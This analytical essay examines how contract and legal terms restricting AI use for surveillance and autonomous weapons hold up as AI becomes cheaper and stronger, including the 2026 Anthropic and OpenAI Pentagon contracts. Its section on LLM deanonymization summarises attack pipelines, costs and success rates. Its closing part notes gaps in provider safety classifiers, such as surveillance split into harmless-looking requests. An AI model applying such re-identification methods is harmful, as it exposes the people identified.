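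Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any, a gap that CSET identified in 2023. BIS (2026) gave advances in cloud computing as the reason for a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total covers "linked" data centres that share their work as one. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

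Counting the total avoids the mistake of the 1990s, when the limit applied to each machine separately. But a company might still rent just under 12 million TPP from each of ten data centres with no link to one another. The 12 million limit will also become stricter over time if nobody changes it. At 21,000 TPP a chip, about 570 chips reach it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance in a common kind of AI arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. If TPP grows at that rate, about 50 chips will reach the limit in five years, and exporters will have a good argument for raising it again.

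### Test scores

A test score measures capability more directly than a count of operations does. But a test that looks very hard when drafters choose it may soon be easy. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

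Suppose a contract signed in July 2025 had imposed a duty once any model scored 50%. The parties might have expected that to take many years, but it took at most 14 months. If the duty was ready to apply, the trigger would have worked without new negotiation. But adding a stricter duty at 99% would have left little room to distinguish one generation of models from the next. The drafters would also have to specify the version of the test and how much computation a model may use on each problem, because a small allowance can keep its score low.

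Companies like to advertise high scores in mathematics, so few would deliberately make their models do badly on a famous test. They would have more reason to do so if the test's only effect was to restrict their customers. But a famous test may measure the wrong ability. A model that cannot solve a research problem in number theory may still be able to work out from purchased records who attends which church. The trigger for a limit on surveillance should be a test of that task, using records of invented people.

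### Restrictions that should lapse and restrictions that should tighten

The reason for a restriction determines whether it should loosen or tighten as AI improves. Amodei refused to supply the Pentagon with AI for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, because today's systems are "simply not reliable enough". He left open their later use, writing that they might prove critical for national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research on making them reliable. By contrast, he objected to mass domestic surveillance because AI makes it powerful.

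As AI improves, the objection about reliability weakens but the objection about power grows stronger. A contract therefore needs to tie each restriction to its own measure, because relaxing both when a model passed a reliability test would permit mass surveillance just as it became most effective.

Even the weapons restriction should not depend only on a test of the model. Amodei also said that these weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and a higher score at recognising targets would not create them. Total errors also matter, and they can rise even as the error rate falls. A weapon that misidentifies one target in a hundred makes about two such errors a year if an army uses it 200 times. If engineers make it ten times as reliable and the army then uses it 10,000 times a year, it makes about ten.

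Reliable autonomous weapons may also give too much power to whoever commands them, since a leader with thousands of them depends less on soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order. People who hold this view should write it into the contract as a separate reason for the restriction, because if the contract mentions only unreliability, they will have trouble defending the restriction once the weapons become reliable. If unreliability is their only objection, the contract can name the evidence that would end the restriction and require whoever wants to end it to produce that evidence.

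### A price trigger for surveillance

For mass surveillance, the most useful index is probably the cost of reviewing one person, because in the budget example that cost determined how many people the agency could afford to review. A contract might provide:

"Once any system on sale, or any system the Agency uses, can review one person's purchased records for less than $50, the Agency shall count the people it reviews, let an outside auditor check the count, and get a court's approval before reviewing anyone outside an open case."

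This clause imposes no requirement while a review costs $600. Once a review costs fifty cents, the agency can still review its 16,000 open cases, but it needs a court's approval to review anyone else. Because the parties have set the figure in writing, the clause takes effect even if the price falls in small steps, which might never meet Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test.

If the price falls from $600 to fifty cents at a steady rate over three years, it drops about tenfold a year, so setting the figure at $300 instead of $30 would bring the duties forward by only about a year. Setting it at ten cents would be a serious mistake, because the agency could review as many people as it could afford at fifty cents each before any duty applied.

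How the parties measure the cost matters much more. Suppose the agency spends $5 million to build a system that then costs fifty cents a person to run. If it reviews only its open cases, the average cost is $313 per case, far above the $50 trigger. The average would not fall below $50 until the agency had reviewed about 101,000 people, so the clause would take effect only after the mass review had begun. The contract should therefore base the trigger on the cost of reviewing one more person, which is fifty cents from the start.

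An agency could avoid the trigger by adding costs. If it paid a clerk $60 to spend an hour checking each result, the price would stay above $50, but the budget would cover only about 165,000 people, which is still many more than before but far fewer than 20 million. The contract should exclude costs that exist only on paper, such as a fee that one government office charges another, because they would protect nobody.

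The agency could get around the clause more effectively by splitting the work. It could run a crude filter over all 200 million adults at a cent each, for $2 million, and say that it "reviews" only the people the filter selects, at $100 each. To prevent this, the contract has to define "review" to include any automated screening of a person's records.

The agency should not certify its own costs. In 2002 the government relied on a prediction from companies that wanted to sell computers, and it was wrong. The January 2026 chip rule is a better model. It requires an independent American laboratory to choose and test a sample from each batch before export. A similar laboratory could write records for 1,000 invented people and publish the lowest price at which any system on sale reviews them to a stated standard of accuracy. The agency could not influence that price by changing its accounts.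 The laboratory would not know about cheaper systems that the agency had built in secret, so an auditor with the right clearance would have to check those.

A trigger is worth this effort only if the duties are too burdensome to accept while reviews are expensive. Counting people costs little, and an agency that reviews 670 people outside its open cases could perhaps ask a court about each of them. If both sides expect the price of a review to fall below $50 during the contract, they may do better to omit the trigger and apply the duties from the first day.

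## Standards that move with what is feasible

The $50 trigger for reviewing a person's records depends on a number, and the parties may choose the wrong one. A feasibility standard refers instead to whatever is practical or usual when somebody applies it, so its reach changes with technology without anyone having to amend it. As tools improve, some of these standards cover more and others cover less.

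### "Means reasonably likely to be used"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the definition, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Relevant factors include the cost, the time required, the available technology and technological developments. More data should therefore count as personal as identification becomes cheaper.

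The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR had a similar test, which the EU's Court of Justice applied in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that federal government websites were storing visitors' IP addresses. These addresses changed from one connection to the next, and only the visitor's internet provider knew who had used each one. The Court held that they were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the visitor's name from the provider, and German law seemed to offer one after a cyberattack. It added that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

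In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular should get compensation, and invited their comments. It gave some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The Court held that such data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", the first time it had said so explicitly, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*. The data can be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to find the names. But the Board still had to tell the commenters who the recipients would be, because that duty depended on whether the Board itself could identify the commenters when it collected the comments.

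So the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, limits this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If a company is reasonably likely to pass a dataset to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data are personal for both. The EDPB also doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, since the parties can revise or ignore it. An AI company's terms against identifying people would therefore not be enough to make a dataset anonymous.

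In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not become personal for its holder "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means" of identification, according to the wording quoted in the National Law Review. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected that this misstated *SRB*, Osborne Clarke reports. A Council presidency draft in February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, and another draft in May also left it out. On 1 July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the Parliament's position, also opposed it. The member states could not agree on the wider package, so the original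 definition still applied when Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the work would pass to the Irish presidency.

### Identifying people with language models

Researchers measure these attacks by recall (the share of people in the test whom the attacker correctly identifies) and precision (the share of the attacker's answers that are right). Three experiments compared an older method with a newer one on the same data.

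*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on the forum Hacker News. The researchers removed names and links from the accounts, then tried to find each profile's owner among about 89,000 forum users. One language model summarised people's posts, a search by similarity of meaning produced 100 candidates, and two more models chose and checked a match. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents two of a person's film ratings, with errors added, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, then asked agents with web search to name those people.

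| Data | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn (recall at 99% precision) | 0.1%, statistical matching | 45.1%, language models |
| Netflix, two ratings a person (share matched) | 56.0% to 60.2%, statistical matching | 79.2%, GPT-5; 53.3%, Claude 4.5 |
| 143 of the 822 interviews (share named) | 42.0%, GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.1%, GPT-5.6 Terra |

The Netflix result is mixed, since one of the two agents did no better than the 2008 method. The last row exaggerates how often such an attack works, because Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those that at least one model had solved. Across all 822, the best models identified 47% to 48%. GPT-4.1 Mini was also a small, cheap model in its day, so the gap doesn't measure progress alone. For the legal test, it matters more that Kimi K3 did as well as the best commercial models, because anyone can download it and no company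 can withdraw it.

In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues let an agent search the open web for 338 Hacker News users. It identified 67% of them at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 a profile, or $1.50 to $6 for each correct name. People who hide their identity are harder to find than people who advertise it, so recall would probably be lower for them.

### One dataset before and after

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The next day, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told the company that language models could identify some of the participants. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes matching six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Wen and Li later ran an attack on all 1,250 interviews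 and kept only names that came up repeatedly, which left 43. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53 cases, some narrowed only to a small group such as a paper's authors. Nobody has confirmed these matches with the participants.

To apply Recital 26 to this dataset, suppose first that only people could do the work. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes a British test in which researchers spent an average of about three hours searching the web for each target. At that rate, 1,250 interviews would take 3,750 hours, or $225,000 at $60 an hour. If the researchers found the same 43 people, each name would cost about $5,200, which a court could reasonably call disproportionate for almost anyone. At Li's price, one pass through the dataset costs at most $625. Even with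 repeat runs to check the promising names, the total would stay below $20 for each person found.

The second calculation makes it hard to call the interviews anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so 43 identifiable people would bring the whole file under the GDPR unless the holder separated them out. Whether the interviews were anonymous before language models is less clear than the totals suggest, because a rival interested in one interview could always have spent three hours on it. Anthropic did not rely on anonymity. It told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

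A dataset can remain non-personal even as identifying people becomes cheaper. The European Commission requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines after removing rare terms, exact locations and all but short fragments of each person's history. Between 19 October and 9 November 2026, d'Entremont and colleagues used language models to try to find 98,501 people in this data, mostly speakers at conferences and others who had attended public events. Google checked their answers. They found 0.094%, or about 93 people, at an average of three hours and €105 each. They judged the risk insignificant because it was below their threshold of 0.47%, although they conceded that €105 would deter nobody. Alphabet paid for the study, but the low figure did not help its case against sharing the data. It had earlier reported identifying several people from a draft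 version in under two hours.

### Devices "not in general public use"

In 1992 a federal agent who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana pointed a thermal imager at his home from across the street. Part of the building was unusually warm, which suggested high-intensity lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search. Under Justice Scalia's rule, the police presumptively need a warrant if they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could previously have learned only by entering it.

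The rule protects people from rare devices, but the police can argue that its wording lets them use common ones. Justice Stevens, dissenting, called this "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as such equipment becomes easier to get. He pointed out that anyone could already rent a thermal imager. Today a thermal camera that plugs into a phone costs a few hundred dollars. Scalia answered that the condition came from an earlier case about aircraft, which the Court had no reason to reconsider. In another aircraft case, *Florida v. Riley* (1989), Justice O'Connor's deciding vote depended on how regularly the public flew at 400 feet, the height from which police in a helicopter had looked into a greenhouse.

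Courts have not yet had to take this reasoning to its conclusion. In 2018 a federal appeals court applied *Kyllo* to electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. It found that collecting the readings was a search, though a reasonable one, and noted that only part of the industry had adopted the meters. Most American homes now have them. Chatbots are also in general public use by any ordinary measure, so police who used one to work out from the readings when a family sleeps could argue that any member of the public has the same tool. The best answer to that argument is that the public doesn't have access to the readings.

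The "reasonable expectation of privacy" test can weaken in the same way, since a surveillance programme that lasts long enough may change what people expect, which helps to make the programme lawful. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Kyllo* that critics call the test circular. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it had considered what would happen if the government announced on television that it would enter homes without warrants. Nobody would then expect privacy, and the Court thought judges should instead ask what people are entitled to. In *Chatrie*, the Court similarly relied on the Fourth Amendment's purpose of placing "obstacles in the way of a too permeating police surveillance".

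Some evidence also suggests that expectations are fairly stable. Kugler and Strahilevitz's *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017) reports surveys of Americans before and after the Court's 2014 ruling on phone searches. Expectations of privacy rose slightly after the ruling and then returned to their earlier level. But many people never heard of the ruling, so the surveys are a weak test of how expectations change when cameras and trackers become part of daily life. The parties to a contract also cannot count on a judge to replace what people expect with what they deserve.

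### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and kept this phrase in the January 2023 revision, which OpenAI's 2026 contract cites.

Suppose an operator needs three minutes to check a proposed target, or 20 an hour, and a new AI system proposes 600 an hour. One commander decides that appropriate judgment still means checking every target properly, so the unit attacks no more than 20 an hour. Another lets the operator approve each target in six seconds. A third approves an area and a time in advance and leaves the rest to the system, arguing that it now makes fewer mistakes than the operator. All three can say they are following the directive, though the first has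 kept the limit strict and the third has nearly removed it.

*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten written in consultation with an expert in national security law, quotes the US government as calling "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ even between functions of one weapon. The post objects that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's defences against incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before use. But those officials work for the Pentagon too, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. As technology improves, the standard will therefore become stricter only if the people applying it want it to.

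### A test for drafters

Before adopting a feasibility standard, a drafter can ask whether its benchmark measures the power of the user or the habits of the public.

| Wording | What it measures | Coverage as technology improves and spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone | What the holder of the data, or someone who may receive it, can do | Grows |
| A device "not in general public use" | What the public owns and uses | Shrinks |
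| A "reasonable expectation of privacy", if judges treat it as a fact about the public | What people are used to | Shrinks |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | What the commander considers enough | Depends on the commander |

A duty that applies "where practicable" depends on the power to comply, which can increase or decrease as AI becomes more capable, rather than on the power to do harm, which is what matters. For example, AI may make it practicable to black out bystanders' names in a million files, but it is impracticable for an analyst to read that many. A drafter who wants the analyst to keep reading each file should leave out "where practicable" and limit the number of files.

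A contract for purchased data could borrow the European wording: "The Agency shall treat records as identifying a person if the Agency, or anyone likely to receive the records from it, could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used." An agency that bought location records without names could not call them anonymous once a model could supply the names for a few dollars each. The clause would apply even if the agency had not yet run the model.

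### Notice and predictability

A standard that expands by itself can put people in breach even if they have done nothing new. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymous data become personal again when the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, and the holder is accountable for using them. No official number marks that point, so D'Entremont and colleagues had to derive their own threshold of 0.47%, which the risk exceeded under some less favourable assumptions. They also point out that the Commission seems to have considered the average risk, while the EDPB's draft requires an insignificant risk for every person whose searches are in the data. A company could therefore meet a test based on average risk and still fail the EDPB's.

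The GDPR also risks reaching too far. If almost any detail can help identify someone, the law may apply to almost everything. A researcher who studies old interviews would then have many of the same duties as a company that profiles its customers. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

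The objection about notice is weaker where an organisation chooses to keep the data, because it can follow the published experiments and the European test already includes reasonably foreseeable technology. The people in the dataset usually cannot know who holds it, let alone test it. The EDPB also spares holders who assessed their data under its predecessor's 2014 guidance from repeating the assessment, though it recommends periodic checks. This exemption reduces coverage, because an assessment from 2019 could not have covered what an agent does for 50 cents.

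A wider definition also cannot recall data that people have already copied. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches under code numbers instead of names. Twenty years later, Ko and colleagues selected 40 of the search histories, and their agent matched ten of them to names. The law now covers those names, but that does not make them any safer. A drafter should therefore also restrict publication of data that are anonymous only because identification is still expensive.

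A contract can make the standard more predictable by fixing when its requirements can change. Each year, an independent laboratory could use the best models available to try to identify people in a sample of the agency's records, and its finding would bind both sides until the next test. The agency would know its duties for the year, but a new model could identify people up to twelve months before those duties changed. For criminal penalties, it would be fairer to punish only conduct after the laboratory publishes its finding. *Kyllo*'s standard is not clearly more predictable, since police officers have no list of the devices in general public use.

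## Contracts that allow "all lawful uses"

The clause suggested above for purchased data copies a test from European law into a contract. A drafter can also refer to a test in another law or policy without copying it. The reference is static if it adopts that law or policy as it stood on a stated date, and dynamic if it includes later amendments.

Suppose a contract signed in 2026 lets an agency use a model for "any search that the Records Act allows", and this invented Act requires a court's approval for searches of more than 1,000 people. In 2028 legislators repeal the requirement. If the contract's reference to the Act is static, the agency still needs approval to use the model for searches that large, and if it is dynamic, the agency doesn't. Now suppose legislators had instead lowered the number to 100. A dynamic reference would bring the lower number into the contract. With a static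 reference, the agency would still have to obey the new limit, because no contract can excuse it from the law, but the supplier couldn't treat an unapproved search of 500 people as a breach of contract.

Drafters often don't say whether they mean the law as it stands at signing or the law as it changes. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court interpreted a 1945 statute that gave international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but much less by the time people in India sued the corporation, part of the World Bank group, over a power plant it had financed. The Court held that a reference to a general subject follows the law as it changes, while a reference to a statute by its title or section number normally adopts the text of that date. Courts apply this rule to statutes,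 and with a contract they look for what the parties meant. But the rule fits ordinary usage, since a driver who promises an employer to obey "the traffic laws" has promised to obey them as they change.

### The dispute of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Officials had 180 days to do so (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's models under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and its CEO, Dario Amodei, refused.

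On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. On 2 March, after users and employees protested, OpenAI added terms on surveillance.

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's actions as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by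 two votes to one. The majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both lawsuits are about the designation, so neither will settle what a customer may do under an "all lawful uses" term.

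### OpenAI's surveillance terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the terms the company considers most important, but not the whole contract. A definition or a clause on remedies elsewhere in the contract could change what those terms mean.

The main permission lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI considers this safe partly because the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and told the company it had no plans for any. Astral Codex Ten objects that agencies may lawfully analyse most purchased data in bulk, so the permission covers much of the surveillance people fear. As in the budget example, such a permission allows far more in practice when analysis is cheap.

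One sentence in the February terms is aimed at this problem. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the surveillance laws listed in the contract. But a programme could monitor every adult in the country and still be constrained, for example by a rule that a supervisor must sign off on each batch of names.

The March terms are stronger. They bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. They add that "the Department understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. This addresses Amodei's example directly, but how much it prevents depends on the exact wording.

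The promise begins with "consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). OpenAI treats the promise as a ban in its own right. Tillipman thinks the opening words could either reinforce the ban or limit it, and that the structure of the terms favours reading them as a limit. In that case, the Pentagon would have given up only surveillance that the law already forbids.

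The sentence about purchased data gives OpenAI a good answer. Courts prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a contract some effect, and that sentence would have almost none if the promise went no further than the law, because no federal statute generally stops agencies from buying such data. The two readings would have allowed much the same conduct in practice when bulk analysis was expensive, but the choice between them could now decide whether the Pentagon may profile a whole population.

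OpenAI omits the word "intentionally" when it summarises the promise as meaning that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance". Tillipman warns that the qualifier could "swallow the prohibition", because an official can describe almost any programme as having some other aim. Suppose 3% of the messages that a military unit reads while monitoring foreigners involve an American. An analyst who reads 200 messages a day sees six of these. A model that processes ten million a day finds 300,000 and can file each one under the American's name, though the unit's intention is still to monitor foreigners.

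OpenAI says the Pentagon assured it that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the system without a new agreement. That excludes the most likely users for now, but the assurance is not in the published wording. Tillipman suggests two better solutions. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include information about Americans that a task will foreseeably produce, or it could make the Pentagon follow a set procedure whenever such information appears. The procedure might require staff to log the information and delete it.

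Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, finds the words "the Department understands" strange, since the obvious way to write a ban was "this limitation prohibits". A government lawyer might argue that an understanding is weaker than a promise and can change. OpenAI presents the sentence containing those words as making its principles as clear as possible, and a court would probably hold the Pentagon to it, because American contract law generally favours the meaning that one side knew the other had relied on.

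Carson's point about the verbs seems more serious. "Tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest watching somebody over time. A query for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight to New York is arguably neither. When such a query took months of work, an agency had to pick people and follow them. If it takes little work, the agency can ask a new question about the whole population every morning without following anybody. The terms also leave "personal or identifiable information" undefined, so the Pentagon could argue that location records without names fall outside the ban.

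### Whether the contract fixes the law of February 2026

Astral Codex Ten points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the limits would still apply if the government later loosened those rules. The published wording clearly supports this claim for only one of the laws and policies it cites.

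| Reference in the published terms | Date attached | Likely result if the government loosens the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" and "applicable law" | None | The Pentagon may do more |
| Human control of weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires it | None | The ban covers less |
| Testing of autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09 | 25 January 2023 | The duty to test stays the same |
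| The National Security Act of 1947 and FISA of 1978 | Only the year in each title | Open to argument |
| Executive Order 12333 and "applicable DoD directives" | None | The limit weakens |

OpenAI treats the date on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, as part of a general freeze on the laws and policies the contract cites. But the date shows that the drafters knew how to fix a version, which makes it harder to argue that they meant to fix the others without saying so. The date also applies only to the duty to test. The ban on using the system to independently direct weapons applies where the Pentagon policy in force at the time "requires human control". That policy could change. If models make analysis easy, they may propose more targets than officers can check, which could give the Pentagon a reason to relax it.

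The years in the two Acts' titles do not settle which version applies either. In 2008, Congress added the part of FISA that now allows the NSA to monitor foreigners' messages, and nobody supposes the parties meant to return to the 1978 law. Under the reasoning in *Jam*, citing an Act by its title suggests the version in force at signing, which helps OpenAI. The same reasoning hurts OpenAI on "applicable law", because that phrase refers to a general subject.

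OpenAI's head of national security partnerships has said that the company intended "all lawful use" to mean lawful under the law at the time of signing. The Astral Codex Ten guest post calls this "highly non-standard", and a national security law expert whom its contributors consulted agreed. The post also argues that the later clauses do not automatically override the opening permission. If Congress weakened FISA in 2027, the Pentagon could rely on the permission and OpenAI on the list of laws, and a court would have to decide which prevailed. A permission to do whatever is "lawful" reads more naturally as referring to the law on the day of use, although American courts often presume that a contract incorporates the law in force when the parties sign it.

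Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, is probably the weakest limit in the list. A president can replace it in a day, and may be able to remove the limit without changing the public text. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it.

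The memorandum on AI in national security was in force when OpenAI signed, but the Trump administration rescinded it in June 2026. If the contract fixes all surveillance and weapons policy as of February, as OpenAI claims, the Pentagon may still have to follow parts of that memorandum when it uses OpenAI's models. But the published terms don't mention it. The parties could have avoided most of these arguments with one sentence: "References to law and policy mean the versions in force on 28 February 2026, or any later version that is stricter, and they prevail over every permission in this agreement."

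### The gaps that a freeze preserves

Even that sentence would not address purchased data. Agencies could lawfully buy it in February 2026, so a contract that fixed the law as of that month would still allow the purchases. Freezing the law protects against later amendments, but not against the law covering less of what agencies can do. If reviewing one person's records costs fifty cents at signing and a tenth of a cent three years later, the frozen law restrains the agency no more than the current law does.

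Freezing the law at a fixed date can also leave out later protections. Four months after OpenAI signed, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that even two hours of phone location data can require a warrant. A contract that fixed the Fourth Amendment as courts understood it in February would not include that ruling. The Pentagon would still have to obey it, but a supplier might not be able to treat a violation as a breach of contract. The words "or any later version that is stricter" should therefore cover court decisions as well as statutes.

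### The secret meaning of "relevant"

A law's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FBI to obtain business records with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. In March 2006 Congress added a requirement that the government show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The Justice Department presented this as a safeguard.

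Two months later the court accepted the government's argument that the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States were relevant. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. Almost none of the calls were connected to terrorism, but the government argued that the NSA needed all the records to find the few that were. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it the next month.

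So for nine years the programme was lawful according to the only interpreters whose reading counted. A supplier whose contract allowed "all lawful uses" would have had no grounds to object, and for the first seven years it might not have known there was anything to object to. A static reference would not have helped, since the government relied on words Congress had just enacted.

The argument about relevance also gets stronger as analysis improves. The phone records counted as relevant because a computer could search all of them for connections. A language model can search messages, receipts and camera footage for much subtler hints, so by the same reasoning almost any collection of data could be relevant to almost any investigation.

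Tillipman sees control over interpretation as the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce. OpenAI accepted limits defined by existing law and Pentagon policy, which makes the government the "first and often only interpreter in the moment". A supplier can gain some control over interpretation by defining the important words in the contract. It can also ask the Pentagon to show the supplier's security-cleared lawyers any legal opinion that officials rely on when they use the system on Americans' data. The government might refuse, but the supplier would then at least know that it had agreed to an interpretation it could not see.

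### What a supplier can do about a breach

If OpenAI concluded that the Pentagon had broken the surveillance terms, its options would depend on the type of contract, which it has not disclosed. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep performing during a dispute and claim compensation afterwards through the Contract Disputes Act. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon's AI deals are "other transactions", which fall outside the main procurement rules. Tillipman explains that the Act does not apply to these, so the supplier has only the dispute procedures and termination rights that it negotiated. Either way, a decision could come months or years after the disputed use.

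OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. Tillipman replies that the surveillance would already have happened by then, and that termination may not be possible in practice. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. Hegseth had also warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

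Ambiguous wording makes termination even riskier. If wrongly ending a contract would cost a supplier $300 million, and its lawyers see a 40% chance of losing in court, termination has an expected cost of $120 million, plus any lost business. Many companies would accept a doubtful use instead. The terms are therefore weakest in unclear cases, which new capabilities tend to produce.

Sometimes the AI company has no contract with the user. Claude was made available on the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In such an arrangement, the limits on use may depend on a separate commercial agreement between the AI company and the integrator, the company that builds the model into its own product.

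A contract could provide a faster way to settle disputes than a lawsuit. The parties might agree that the Pentagon will suspend a disputed use until an arbitrator with a security clearance rules on it, within ten days. The Pentagon would insist on an exception for emergencies. That exception should require a senior official to sign off on each use and report it to the arbitrator, or officials may come to treat every use as an emergency.

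### Technical controls

OpenAI's strongest reply to its critics is that it has safeguards beyond the contract's terms. It runs its models only on cloud servers and controls what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Employees with security clearances also work alongside the government. OpenAI says this setup lets it verify for itself that nobody is crossing its red lines. Tillipman agrees that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because software can stop a use before it happens.

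Anthropic had no comparable controls at the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's restrictions there were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Software on those models scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI's claim to have better protection therefore has some merit if its controls work as it describes.

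The limits in OpenAI's contract look less secure against autonomous weapons than the company suggests. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. Astral Codex Ten answers that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. Because an enemy can jam the connection, the cloud-only rule restricts some autonomous weapons, but it doesn't prevent all of them.

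Surveillance is also hard to detect from a single request. A request to summarise one person's purchases looks harmless whether it is the only one that day or one of 20 million. Because OpenAI runs the servers, it could notice when one office has asked about a million people. To do that, it would have to set its software to look for that pattern and know enough about the Pentagon's work to tell surveillance from a payroll job.

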